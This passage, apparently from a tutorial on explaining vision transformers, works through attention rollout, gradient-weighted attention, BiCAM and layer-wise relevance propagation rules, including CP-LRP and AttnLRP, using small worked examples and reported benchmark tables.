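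Now suppose that each token holds a single number, which also serves as its attention value, and that the network has no MLP or LayerNorm. The class token starts at 0, patch 1 at 4 and patch 2 at −1. After layer 1 they hold 0.6, 3.6 and −1.4, and after layer 2 the class token holds 2.6, which is the target. The rollout scores are 0.23 for patch 1 and 0.27 for patch 2. With the attention weights held fixed, patch 1 contributes 4 × 0.23 × 4 = 3.68 and patch 2 contributes 4 × 0.27 × (−1) = −1.08, where the first 4 in each product cancels rollout's two halvings. Rollout therefore scores patch 2 higher, even though patch 2 lowered the target. In a network this simple, rollout scores would be proportional to the contributions only if both patches held the same number.

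Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention scores. The average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The result generalised poorly to a sentiment classifier, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead and found correlations of only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

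They also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as pipe capacities and finds the largest flow from each input to the output. It predicted the effect of blanking an input about as well as rollout did, but its computation time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so it is impractical for a ViT with 197 tokens.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues used rollout for the heatmaps in their original ViT paper, and it is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends it as a more direct record of how the network routes information than gradient-based maps. That is a reasonable use, but a record of routing doesn't measure how much each input contributes to the output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrices encode, not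 for the network's actual hidden states.

### Weighting attention by the gradient

Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf brought the values, the later layers and the class back in by multiplying each attention weight by the derivative of the target with respect to that weight. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), the procedure for a ViT is:

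1. Run the network and store the attention matrix A of every head in every layer.
2. Backpropagate from the target to get ∇A, the derivative with respect to each attention weight.
3. Multiply ∇A by A entry by entry, set negative results to zero and average over the heads. Call the result Ā.
4. Start with R = I and go through the layers from first to last, replacing R with R + Ā·R.
5. Use the class token's row of R as the patch scores.

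In f, the derivative with respect to the attention weight x₁ is x₂ = 3, so the weight times its gradient is 2 × 3 = 6, the full contribution of the attention term. With the identity matrix added for the residual, the scores are (0, 6, 1). These match Input×Gradient with the attention weight held constant, but only because x₃ = 1. The identity matrix would give x₃ a score of 1 even if its value were 5. The patch that determined the attention weight gets a score of 0, as with raw attention and rollout.

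In the three-token network, the derivatives for the class token's weights in layer 2 are the numbers the tokens hold at that point, 0.6, 3.6 and −1.4. Multiplying by the weights gives 0.12, 2.16 and −0.28, and step 3 sets the last to 0. In layer 1, the products for the weights on patch 1 are 0.96, 0.24 and 0.08 in the three rows. Those for patch 2 are all negative, so they become 0. Accumulating the layers gives patch 1 a score of 1.12 × 0.96 + 2.16 × 1.24 = 3.75 and patch 2 a score of 0. The ranking is now correct, but the scores no longer sum to the target, and patch 2 looks irrelevant instead of harmful.

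Later papers list this method as GenAtt, TransMM, GAE or Grad×AttnRoll. An earlier version, often called TransAtt, appeared in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) and multiplied the gradient by relevances from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of by the attention weights. Chefer and colleagues compared both versions on ViT-Base by masking parts of ImageNet photographs and measuring the area under the accuracy curve, in percent:

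| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 45.55 | 23.99 |
| Rollout | 53.10 | 20.05 |
| LRP relevance × attention, no gradient | 52.88 | 18.23 |
| LRP relevance × gradient (2020) | 54.16 | 17.03 |
| Attention × gradient (2021) | 54.61 | 17.32 |

Replacing the relevances with plain attention weights improved one score slightly and worsened the other. It also made the method much easier to implement, since LRP needs custom code for every layer. Leaving the gradient out of the 2020 version worsened both scores. Using only the last layer of that version still gave scores of 52.43 and 18.01, so most of its performance came from the weighting rather than from tracing attention back through the network.

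The gradient also makes the map depend on the class. When Chefer and colleagues explained the correct label instead of the predicted one, the 2021 scores improved to 55.67 and 16.72. Rollout produces the same map for both labels. But the gradients still pass through LayerNorm and the other operations that distort them. Mehri and colleagues applied their LibraGrad repairs to this method and raised its scores on all six models in one comparison.

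### The cost of discarding negative evidence

Setting negative products to zero keeps them from cancelling the few large positive products that the method is supposed to show. *Grad-SAM* (2022) reports that most attention weights are close to zero and that many of these have negative gradients. The resulting negative products are small, but their sum can be large enough to cancel the positive ones.

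However, step 3 sets negative values to zero before it averages the heads. If one head contributes +0.5 through a patch and another contributes −0.5, the average is 0.25 instead of 0, so a patch with no net effect looks like positive evidence. A patch that is evidence against the class also gets a score of zero or higher, so we can't tell it from blank background.

Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, compared three versions of the method, which use the gradient's positive part, its absolute value or its signed value. The absolute-value version couldn't tell classes apart. The signed version worked well on images with two animals, giving positive scores to the animal in question and negative scores to the other, while the usual positive-part version often gave some positive score to both.

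They then joined each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs to a picture of a zebra and removed tokens in order of score. The signed and positive versions did about equally well when the highest-scoring tokens were removed first. When the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first, the signed version did clearly better because it removed the zebra early, which improved recognition of the original object. The test favors the signed version because the added zebra guarantees strong negative evidence in every image.

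On photographs of a single object, signed maps covered the object poorly. Cui and colleagues suggest that all 1,000 classes rely on the same region in such photographs, so the gradient contrasts the target with a blend of the 999 alternatives. They get clearer maps by choosing one alternative class and explaining the difference between its score and the target's. In one photograph labelled "kite", which the model classified as a bald eagle, this contrast showed the eagle's white head as evidence for "kite". They then found many bald eagles among the training images labelled "kite".

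Multiplying signed matrices can also give a harmful route a positive score. The gradient in an early layer already includes the effect of the later layers, so a harmful route can have a negative entry in both, and the product of the two is positive. In the three-token network, the route through patch 2's own token has entries of −0.16 in layer 1 and −0.28 in layer 2. Their product adds 0.04 to patch 2's score, even though the patch lowered the target. The effect is small here, and patch 2's total is still negative at −1.54.

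### Methods that add layers or skip them

BiCAM avoids these products by adding the layers together. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compute a signed score for each token j in each of the last two thirds of the layers and sum them:

scoreⱼ = Σ_layers Σ_heads αⱼ · (vⱼ · w)

Here αⱼ is the class token's attention to token j, vⱼ is that token's value, and w is the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's attention output. The dot product vⱼ · w is positive if the value of token j pushes the class score up. Su and Luo also soften the attention by dividing the softmax inputs by 2. The method needs one forward and one backward pass.

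For the three-token network, with both layers included and no softening, the results compare as follows:

| Method | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution, attention weights fixed | 3.68 | −1.08 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Rollout | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Attention × gradient, positive part | 3.75 | 0 |
| Attention × gradient, signed | 3.73 | −1.54 |
| BiCAM | 3.12 | −0.52 |

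BiCAM gets both signs right but understates patch 2's contribution. It counts only what the class token receives directly, so it credits patch 1 with the content that patch 2 sent through patch 1's token. In a ViT-Base, BiCAM starts at the fifth of 12 layers, after patch tokens have exchanged information four times.

To test faithfulness, Su and Luo set the 196 patches to zero one at a time, once in ascending order of score and once in descending order. The faithfulness score is the area under the ascending-order curve minus the area under the descending-order curve, so higher is better. AG-CAM, another method in the comparison, also combines attention with gradients but produces only positive scores.

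| Method | ImageNet, lowest first | ImageNet, highest first | ImageNet, faithfulness | VOC images with two classes, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.474 | 0.205 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| "LRP" | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| AG-CAM | 0.530 | 0.161 | 0.369 | 0.427 |
| BiCAM | 0.548 | 0.165 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

The row labelled "LRP" gives results for the 2020 method of Chefer and colleagues, which combines LRP relevances with gradients and discards negative products. BiCAM's lead over that method therefore doesn't show that BiCAM beats pure LRP or the newer LRP rules for transformers.

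BiCAM's lead over AG-CAM on ImageNet comes entirely from the test that removes the lowest-scoring patches first, where it helps to know which patches count against the class. AG-CAM was slightly better at finding the most important patches. BiCAM's lead is larger on images with two classes, as we would expect if the sign of its scores is responsible. But Su and Luo didn't test BiCAM with its negative scores set to zero, and the two methods differ in other ways, so we don't know how much the sign contributes.

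Su and Luo chose the number of layers and the amount of softening on the VOC images, mainly by how well the maps matched object outlines. The maps that match outlines best don't necessarily best predict the effect of removing patches. Using all 12 layers would have raised faithfulness on these images from 0.463 to 0.475, and dividing by 3 instead of 2 would have raised it to 0.490, but both settings matched the outlines less well.

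*FocusViT* (AISTATS 2026) instead uses only the layers that improve faithfulness on validation data. It multiplies attention maps by class gradients and gives each head its own weight. The paper reports better faithfulness and sparser maps than existing methods, and competitive results for robustness and sensitivity to the class. Its lead in faithfulness may partly result from selecting layers on that measure.

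## Layer-wise relevance propagation in ordinary layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through every operation in the network, including the MLPs and the classifier, which attention maps leave out. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, years before vision transformers existed. The method starts by setting the relevance of the output unit to the target's value. It divides this amount among the inputs of the last layer, then divides each share among the inputs of the layer before, and continues until it reaches the pixels.

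### Conservation

Write R_{i←j} for the part of unit j's relevance that goes to its input i. Bach and colleagues impose two conditions:

Σᵢ R_{i←j} = Rⱼ

Rᵢ = Σⱼ R_{i←j}

In layer-wise relevance propagation, each unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives back from all the units it feeds, and it passes on exactly that amount. The total relevance therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel scores add up to T(x), the output being explained. This property is called conservation. It differs from the completeness of Integrated Gradients, where the scores add up to T(x) minus the output for a baseline image.

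Conservation alone doesn't make a map meaningful. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out that giving every pixel an equal share satisfies it, as does giving everything to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues describe a less obvious failure, dividing relevance among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. If contributions of 5 and −3 produce an output of 2, the shares are 1.25 and 0.75, so the input that lowered the output gets a positive score. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, so the map depends on the rule for dividing relevance.

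### The ε-rule on a small network

In a linear layer, input i contributes zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j. The contributions and the bias bⱼ add up to the pre-activation zⱼ, the number that enters the activation function. The ε-rule divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

R_{i←j} = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An activation function such as ReLU has one input and one output, so the identity rule assigns all the relevance of the output to the input.

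Take a network with inputs (2, 1, 3) and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − x₃) = 2

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃) = 3

T = 3h₁ + h₂ = 9

With a negligible ε, the last layer gives h₁ a relevance of 6 and h₂ a relevance of 3. The contributions to h₁ are 4, 1 and −3, which sum to 2, so the rule multiplies each by 6/2. It multiplies each contribution to h₂ by 3/3.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
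| From h₁ | 12 | 3 | −9 | 6 |
| From h₂ | −2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Score | 10 | 5 | −6 | 9 |

Relevance sums to 9 at the output, in the hidden layer (6 + 3) and at the inputs (10 + 5 − 6). The leave-one-out scores are (4, 5, −6). They differ from the input relevances only for x₁, because removing x₁ brings h₁ to zero before x₁'s full contribution has been subtracted.

For g = min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), the activation function min(1, z) has input z = 2 and output 1. The identity rule passes the relevance of 1 back to the sum, and the ε-rule splits it in proportion to the two contributions, giving (0.5, 0.5). LRP thus avoids the zero scores that the gradient gives when the output is saturated.

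### When the ε-rule is only Input×Gradient

In the small network, the derivatives of T are 5, 5 and −2. Multiplying them by the inputs gives (10, 5, −6), the same scores as the ε-rule. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) derived this equivalence, and Ancona and colleagues proved a more general version. At each layer, the ε-rule multiplies by the layer's input and divides by its pre-activation. Most of these factors cancel between layers, leaving the ordinary chain rule, except that the ratio of output to input replaces the slope at each activation function.

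For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The ε-rule therefore gives the same scores as Input×Gradient in a network whose only non-linearities are ReLUs. For min(1, z) at z = 2, the ratio is 0.5 and the slope is 0, which is why LRP and the gradient disagree on g. For GELU, the ratio is the gate itself, so the rule has the same effect as the LibraGrad repair that holds the gate constant. For functions that are not zero at zero, such as the sigmoid, the ratio can become huge when z is close to zero. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores then concentrated on a few inputs.

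The equivalence also means that the ε-rule inherits the gradient's noise. If x₃ in the small network rises from 4.9 to 5.1, the target falls only from 5.2 to 5.1, but the score of x₁ drops from 10 to −2 because h₁ switches off at x₃ = 5.

A larger ε reduces the jump. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses ε = 0.1 in every layer of a ReLU network. This damps units with small pre-activations, though the scores still resemble Input×Gradient. At x₃ = 4.9 the pre-activation of h₁ is 0.1, so this ε would halve the relevance h₁ passes on, and the total would no longer be conserved.

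### Favouring positive contributions

The γ-rule damps the noise without this loss. For a unit with a positive pre-activation, it is

R_{i←j} = (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γ Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

where z⁺ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0 this is the ε-rule without its stabiliser. As γ grows, negative contributions count for less, and in the limit the positive ones share all the relevance, which is the z⁺-rule. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), whose *AttnLRP* extends LRP to attention, favour negative contributions instead when the pre-activation is negative.

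With γ = 1, the contributions to h₁ become 8, 2 and −3, which sum to 7. Its relevance of 6 then splits into 6.86, 1.71 and −2.57. Applying the same rule to h₂ and adding the shares gives the second row below.

| First-layer rule | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | 10 | 5 | −6 | 9 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 6.11 | 3.21 | −0.32 | 9 |
| z⁺-rule | 4.80 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 9 |

Under the ε-rule, h₁ had a relevance of 6 but passed back 15 positive and 9 negative units. With γ = 1, it passes back 8.57 positive and 2.57 negative units. The jump at x₃ = 5 also nearly disappears, with the score of x₁ going from −0.36 to −0.84 as x₃ moves from 4.9 to 5.1.

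The drawback is that a large γ obscures negative evidence. Removing x₃ would raise the target by 6, yet its score is close to zero with γ = 1 and positive under the z⁺-rule. A large γ can therefore mislead someone who wants to know which patches count against a class.

### Deep Taylor Decomposition

Montavon and colleagues wrote that the choice among propagation rules had been "mainly heuristic", and looked for a derivation. Their starting point is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a straight-line formula. If the function is zero at a point x̃ near the input, then

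T(x) ≈ Σᵢ (∂T/∂xᵢ at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

and each term can serve as a score. A suitable x̃ is hard to find for a whole network, so Deep Taylor Decomposition makes a separate expansion for each unit. Each way of choosing x̃ leads to a different rule. For h₁, with weights (2, 1, −1), the choices work out as follows:

| Rule | Comparison point x̃ | Shares of h₁'s relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ε-rule | (0, 0, 0) | (12, 3, −9) |
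| z⁺-rule | (1.2, 0.6, 3) | (4.8, 1.2, 0) |
| w²-rule | (1.33, 0.67, 3.33) | (4, 1, 1) |

The pre-activation of h₁ is zero at all three points, and each set of shares sums to 6. The z⁺-rule reduces the inputs with positive weights and leaves x₃ unchanged, so x₃ gets no share. The w²-rule uses the nearest point where the pre-activation is zero, so it divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

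LRP needs no baseline image, but each of its rules compares the input with a reference value. The ε-rule compares it with zero, so an input of zero gets no relevance, which *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) calls an obvious sign of bias. The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule can both give relevance to a black pixel. Montavon and colleagues derived the zᴮ-rule for pixels by comparing each one with the lowest or highest value it can take.

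They tested the idea on a small network that detected a handwritten digit next to a distractor. Expanding the whole network at once around a nearby point where the output was almost zero lost much of the relevance, while the unit-by-unit rules conserved it.

The derivation has conditions that a ViT doesn't meet. Montavon and colleagues required biases to be zero or negative, which guarantees that a comparison point exists, and the z⁺-rule assumes inputs that are never negative. A trained ViT has both positive and negative biases, and its tokens have both positive and negative entries. In deeper layers, a unit's relevance also depends on everything above it, and Montavon and colleagues replace this dependence with a simple model. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) adds that, in a ReLU network, x̃ must be reachable from the input without the gradient changing on the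 way. Otherwise the approximation error is unbounded.

### The share that falls on biases

Suppose h₁ also had a bias of 2. Its pre-activation would be 4 and its relevance 12, but the ε-rule would still give the inputs 12, 3 and −9, which sum to 6. The other 6 belongs to the bias. There are three common ways to handle it:

| Treatment | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it with the bias | 12 | 3 | −9 | 6 |
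| Divide it equally among the inputs | 14 | 5 | −7 | 0 |
| Leave the bias out of the denominator | 24 | 6 | −18 | 0 |

Achtibat and colleagues prefer the first option. Following Bach and colleagues, they treat a bias as an extra unit whose value is always 1. This conserves relevance, but part of it goes to the biases and never reaches the image.

The other two treatments keep all the relevance on the inputs, but each can distort the scores. Dividing the bias's share equally among the inputs can give relevance to an input whose value is zero, and the ε-rule in the layer below then divides by a number close to zero. When Achtibat and colleagues divided the softmax's bias share this way in a language model, the relevances grew to around 10¹⁵, compared with at most about 4 under their own rule. Omitting the bias can reverse the signs of the scores if the sum of the contributions without it has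 the opposite sign to the sum with it.

The treatment of biases matters when checking whether LRP scores add up to the model's output. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) note that the input scores sum exactly to the output only if every bias in the model is zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to test the code.

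### Chosen rules and equivalent networks

A common objection to LRP is that it fails implementation invariance, because its rules operate on the network's parts and people choose those rules. For example, when g is written as min(1, x₁ + x₂), LRP gives the inputs relevance scores of (0.5, 0.5). When g is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the scores are (0, 0), because the ReLU is off and the outer bias supplies the entire output.

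The γ-rule can give different attributions for the same linear function, depending on how the function is split into layers. Let a = 3x₁ + x₂, b = 2x₁ and y = a − b, so y = x₁ + x₂. At (1, 1), y equals 2. The z⁺-rule assigns all of this to a, then divides it into 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. If we merge the two steps into the single layer y = x₁ + x₂, each input gets 1. The ε-rule gives (1, 1) in both cases.

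Practitioners do merge layers like this. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tests, among other options, merging batch normalisation with the neighbouring linear layer before applying LRP. You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rules for attention also violate implementation invariance.

The usual argument for matching the rule to the type of layer is that this can remove noise that a uniform rule leaves in. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on ViT-Base by measuring the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant parts of an image first, where higher is better. Holding the attention weights constant and using the ε-rule throughout gave 2.53, and switching to the γ-rule raised this to 6.06. The change doesn't seem to be needed for text, where they saw little noise with the ε-rule.

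This shows that the γ-rule's map better predicts the effect of removing patches from that network. The objection still holds, because an equivalent network could get a different map. Achtibat and colleagues also say that γ needs tuning for each model and dataset, so comparisons between LRP and a method with no such setting can depend on how γ was chosen.

### One backward pass

The ε-rule is cheap because software for training networks already does most of the work. For one layer with input x, output f(x) and matrix of derivatives J, the rule is

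R_in = x ⊙ Jᵀ(R_out / (f(x) + ε))

where the division and ⊙ act entry by entry. Multiplication by Jᵀ is ordinary backpropagation. Ancona and colleagues simplify this further by replacing the derivative of each activation function with its output divided by its input, then running a normal backward pass and multiplying the result by the image. Arras and colleagues extend this approach to transformers. Either way, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of patches.

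The γ-rule needs more code because it changes the linear layers. If the inputs are non-negative, a program can use a copy of each layer with weights w + γw⁺ for the backward pass. If some inputs are negative, as in a ViT's tokens, a positive weight can produce a negative contribution, which the copy would amplify. The program then has to separate the contributions by sign.

Most LRP software attaches rules to whole modules, such as a linear layer or an attention block, so a new architecture often needs new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, preprint, December 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to avoid this by attaching rules to 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. DynamicLRP follows the computation graph, the record of operations that PyTorch keeps for backpropagation, and processes each operation only after relevance has arrived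 from everything that used its output.

PyTorch's computation graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so PyTorch doesn't store a and b, but LRP needs their values to divide the relevance between them. DynamicLRP puts a placeholder, called a promise, at the addition and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then divides the relevance and applies the rules it postponed along the way.

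Lee and Millan Arias report that their rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures. In deletion tests, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on a convolutional network, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation, and the two were about equal on a ViT.

Automating the backward pass does not determine which rules to use. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias illustrate their system with a rule that splits relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the two inputs, the kind of split that Bach and colleagues warned about. In a residual connection, an MLP output of −3 added to a token entry of 5 would get 37.5% of the relevance, with the same sign as the token entry's share, even though it reduced that entry. The result can also depend on how the programmer wrote the model. For example, GELU calls for the identity rule as a single operation, but for a rule for products if written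 as its input z times a gate.

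## Carrying relevance through attention

The rules described so far handle linear layers and activation functions, which are all an MLP contains. A transformer layer also has a softmax, products of two matrices that both depend on the image, and LayerNorm. LRP's ordinary rules fail on all three. The two main versions of LRP for transformers, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, handle LayerNorm the same way but differ in how much relevance they assign to the attention weights.

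### Where the ordinary rules fail

In a linear layer the weights are fixed, so all the relevance of a product xᵢwᵢⱼ can go to xᵢ. In the attention step, the output O = AV multiplies attention weights A by values V, and the network computes both from the image. Applying the ε-rule twice, first with V fixed and then with A fixed, would give each factor the full relevance. On f = x₁·x₂ + x₃, this doubles the product's total and gives the same (6, 6, 1) as Input×Gradient. Achtibat and colleagues prove that the total also doubles for whole matrices, and that the z⁺-rule has the same fault. The product QKᵀ, which compares queries with keys, has the same problem.

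Relevance is difficult to carry through the softmax for two reasons. First, the identity rule for activation functions needs a single input for each output, but each softmax output depends on every comparison in its row. Second, the softmax has non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero, since N comparisons of zero give N weights of 1/N. A rule that returns all the relevance to the comparisons can therefore give some to a comparison of zero, which caused the exploding relevances in the previous section.

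A straight-line approximation of LayerNorm around the current token causes the same collapse in relevance as Input×Gradient. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) show that the inputs keep only ε/(Var + ε) of the relevance, where Var is the token's variance and ε is the tiny constant in LayerNorm's denominator. The rest goes to the approximation's constant term, which acts as a bias. Achtibat and colleagues put the bias's share at 99% for a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, though the formula gives 99.9999%.

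Ali and colleagues also work out what Input×Gradient gains or loses in an attention head:

Σ R(inputs) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂T/∂yⱼ

Here yⱼ is the head's output for token j, q is the set of comparisons between tokens before the softmax, and x is the tokens' content. Covⱼ is the covariance of q and x, with token j's attention weights as the probabilities. We can check the equation by multiplying every token by a factor k, as we did for the biases. The content grows with k, which gives the term R(yⱼ). Each comparison is a product of two tokens, so it grows with k² and sharpens the attention, which adds the last term. That term is zero if the comparisons and the content are uncorrelated, but the network computes both from the same tokens. The term can be positive or negative, so Input×Gradient overstates the relevance of some heads and understates that of others.

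### CP-LRP: all relevance to the values

Ali and colleagues avoid the softmax by treating the attention weights as constants. The head then becomes a linear layer, and the ordinary rule applies:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ] · R(yⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is the weight that token j puts on token i. Arras and colleagues call this a "signal-take-all" rule, because the signal gets everything and the number that scales it gets nothing. Researchers had used it earlier for recurrent networks, which also multiply a signal by a computed gate. On f it gives (0, 6, 1).

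For LayerNorm, they hold the denominator constant, which leaves only the subtraction of the mean. For a token with N entries:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N)] · R(yⱼ)

The denominator has dropped out because it would appear above and below the fraction line.

The token (3, 1) shows the difference. LayerNorm subtracts its mean, 2, and divides by its standard deviation, 1, giving (1, −1). If the target is five times the first output plus twice the second, its value is 3. Every token (a, b) with a larger than b normalises to (1, −1), so the gradient is zero and Input×Gradient gives (0, 0). With the denominator held at 1, the target becomes 1.5(a − b), and Input×Gradient gives (4.5, −1.5), which sums to the target value of 3.

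In code, CP-LRP consists of the same `detach` calls that LibraGrad uses for attention and LayerNorm, followed by Input×Gradient. It is usually faster than Input×Gradient alone, and never slower, because there is less to differentiate. It appears as AliLRP in the table of completeness errors in the section on Integrated Gradients.

CP-LRP refers to more than one procedure, so results published under that name can come from different backward passes. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations had no LRP rule for the activation functions in the MLPs, so conservation held only for the attention and normalisation steps. Later implementations use the identity rule for these activation functions.

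Like LibraGrad, CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys, so it can miss a patch that affects the output only by changing the attention weights. The frowning face in the "Despair" example may affect the output only in this way.

### AttnLRP: half to the weights

AttnLRP divides the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. For the output O = AV, the attention weight Aⱼᵢ gets

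R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ [AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)] · R(Oⱼₚ)

where p runs over the entries of the value vector. The formula for Vᵢₚ is the same except that the sum runs over the receiving tokens j. On f, this gives (3, 3, 1). Achtibat and colleagues justify the equal split with the Shapley value, which gives all factors of a product the same share if the baseline is zero.

The weights' half then has to pass through the softmax. AttnLRP uses a straight-line approximation at the current comparisons z, with s as the softmax output:

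R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

The constant term of this approximation keeps its share of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues reject such a bias for LayerNorm because it would absorb nearly all of the relevance, but they argue that softmax has a built-in bias, since it outputs 1/N when all N inputs are zero. The remaining relevance goes to the comparisons, and a second equal split divides it between queries and keys.

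In f the attention weight is an input, so the example stops before the softmax. To include the softmax, suppose the class token attends to two patches with values 5 and 10. The comparisons are 1.39 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The output is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6, so we start with a relevance of 6.

| Relevance of | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, CP-LRP | 4 | 2 | 6 |
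| Values, AttnLRP | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Attention weights, AttnLRP | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Comparisons, AttnLRP | −0.55 | 0 | −0.55 |

For patch 1, the last row is 1.39 × (2 − 0.8 × 3) = −0.55. The negative sign is correct because patch 1 has the smaller value, so more attention to it lowers the output. If its comparison were 0, both weights would be 0.5 and the output would rise to 7.5. Leave-one-out would therefore give the comparison a score of −1.5, nearly three times as large in magnitude.

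The two patches and the query receive 2.45 of the original 6, and the other 3.55 goes to the softmax's bias, so relevance is conserved only if we count the bias. The (3, 3, 1) on f therefore overstates how much relevance the patches that steer attention receive in a real ViT.

Arras and colleagues note that the softmax rule is the same as Input×Gradient. The equal split before this rule halves the Input×Gradient score from −1.11 to −0.55. AttnLRP therefore keeps a scaled-down version of the softmax gradient, while CP-LRP and LibraGrad discard that gradient. LibraGrad's ablation doesn't compare these two options. In standard ViTs, keeping the scaled-down gradient improves the removal scores only slightly.

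For LayerNorm, AttnLRP follows CP-LRP. Achtibat and colleagues add a derivation that approximates the normalisation around a token of zeros instead of the current token. At zero, each output depends only on its own input, so the relevance passes back unchanged. But the denominator there is only 0.001 when ε = 0.000001, so for a token with a variance of 1 the approximation predicts an output about 1,000 times too large. The rule works because it discards that error when it restores the total relevance. Tests are a better reason to trust the rule than this derivation. In LibraGrad's tests, the same repair mattered most for deletion.

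The benefit of the equal split is clearer in language models. Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP and switched to AttnLRP's rules one type of layer at a time:

| Where AttnLRP's rules apply | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (CP-LRP) | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| Attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Attention and gated MLPs | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.78 |
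| Also the routing between MLPs | – | – | 0.96 |

The LLaMA columns give the area between the curves for removing the least and the most relevant tokens first. The Mixtral column gives the share of questions for which the top-scoring token lay in the correct answer. About half of each gain comes from layers outside attention that also multiply two computed quantities. A standard ViT has no such layers, and neither does Flan-T5, a language model that improved only from 0.90 to 0.94.

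### Why vision transformers need the γ-rule

ViT maps remain grainy under both treatments of attention because the ε-rule in the linear layers is still affected by the gradient's noise. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this noise to shattered gradients and suggest that language models show little of it because text consists of discrete symbols.

Depth doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. If the noise came from the number of layers, the ε-rule should do worse on ViT-Large (24 layers) than on ViT-Base (12 layers). With CP-LRP, the ε-rule reached 42% of the γ-rule's removal score on ViT-Base, but 71% and 68% on two versions of ViT-Large (4.96 against 6.97, and 4.07 against 5.99). The models also differ in other ways, so this is only a hint.

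Achtibat and colleagues chose the rules by a grid search. They tried the ε-rule, the γ-rule, the z⁺-rule and a fourth rule, which weights positive and negative contributions separately, on each type of layer and kept the combination that did best when they removed parts of the image. The same combination won for both CP-LRP and AttnLRP:

| Layer | Rule |
|---|---|
| Patch embedding (a convolution) | γ = 0.25 |
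| Linear layers outside attention | γ = 0.05 |
| Maps that produce queries, keys and values | ε-rule |
| Map after the attention step | ε-rule |

A γ of 0.05 greatly changes the relevance a unit passes back when large contributions almost cancel, but it has little effect on most other units. In the small network of the previous section, it changes the shares of h₁'s relevance only from (12, 3, −9) to (11.2, 2.8, −8). Now suppose that a unit with a relevance of 1 has contributions of 100 and −99. The ε-rule passes back 100 and −99, while γ = 0.05 turns the contributions into 105 and −99, which sum to 6, and passes back 17.5 and −16.5. A unit in ViT-Base's MLPs has at least 768 inputs, so near-cancellation is likely to be common.

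The γ-rule can also be applied to the softmax. Because all softmax outputs are positive, the rule can take the form of the simpler z⁺-rule, which counts only positive contributions. This raises faithfulness a little further but takes more computation. When speed matters, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax, as CP-LRP does, and applying the γ-rule only to the linear layers.

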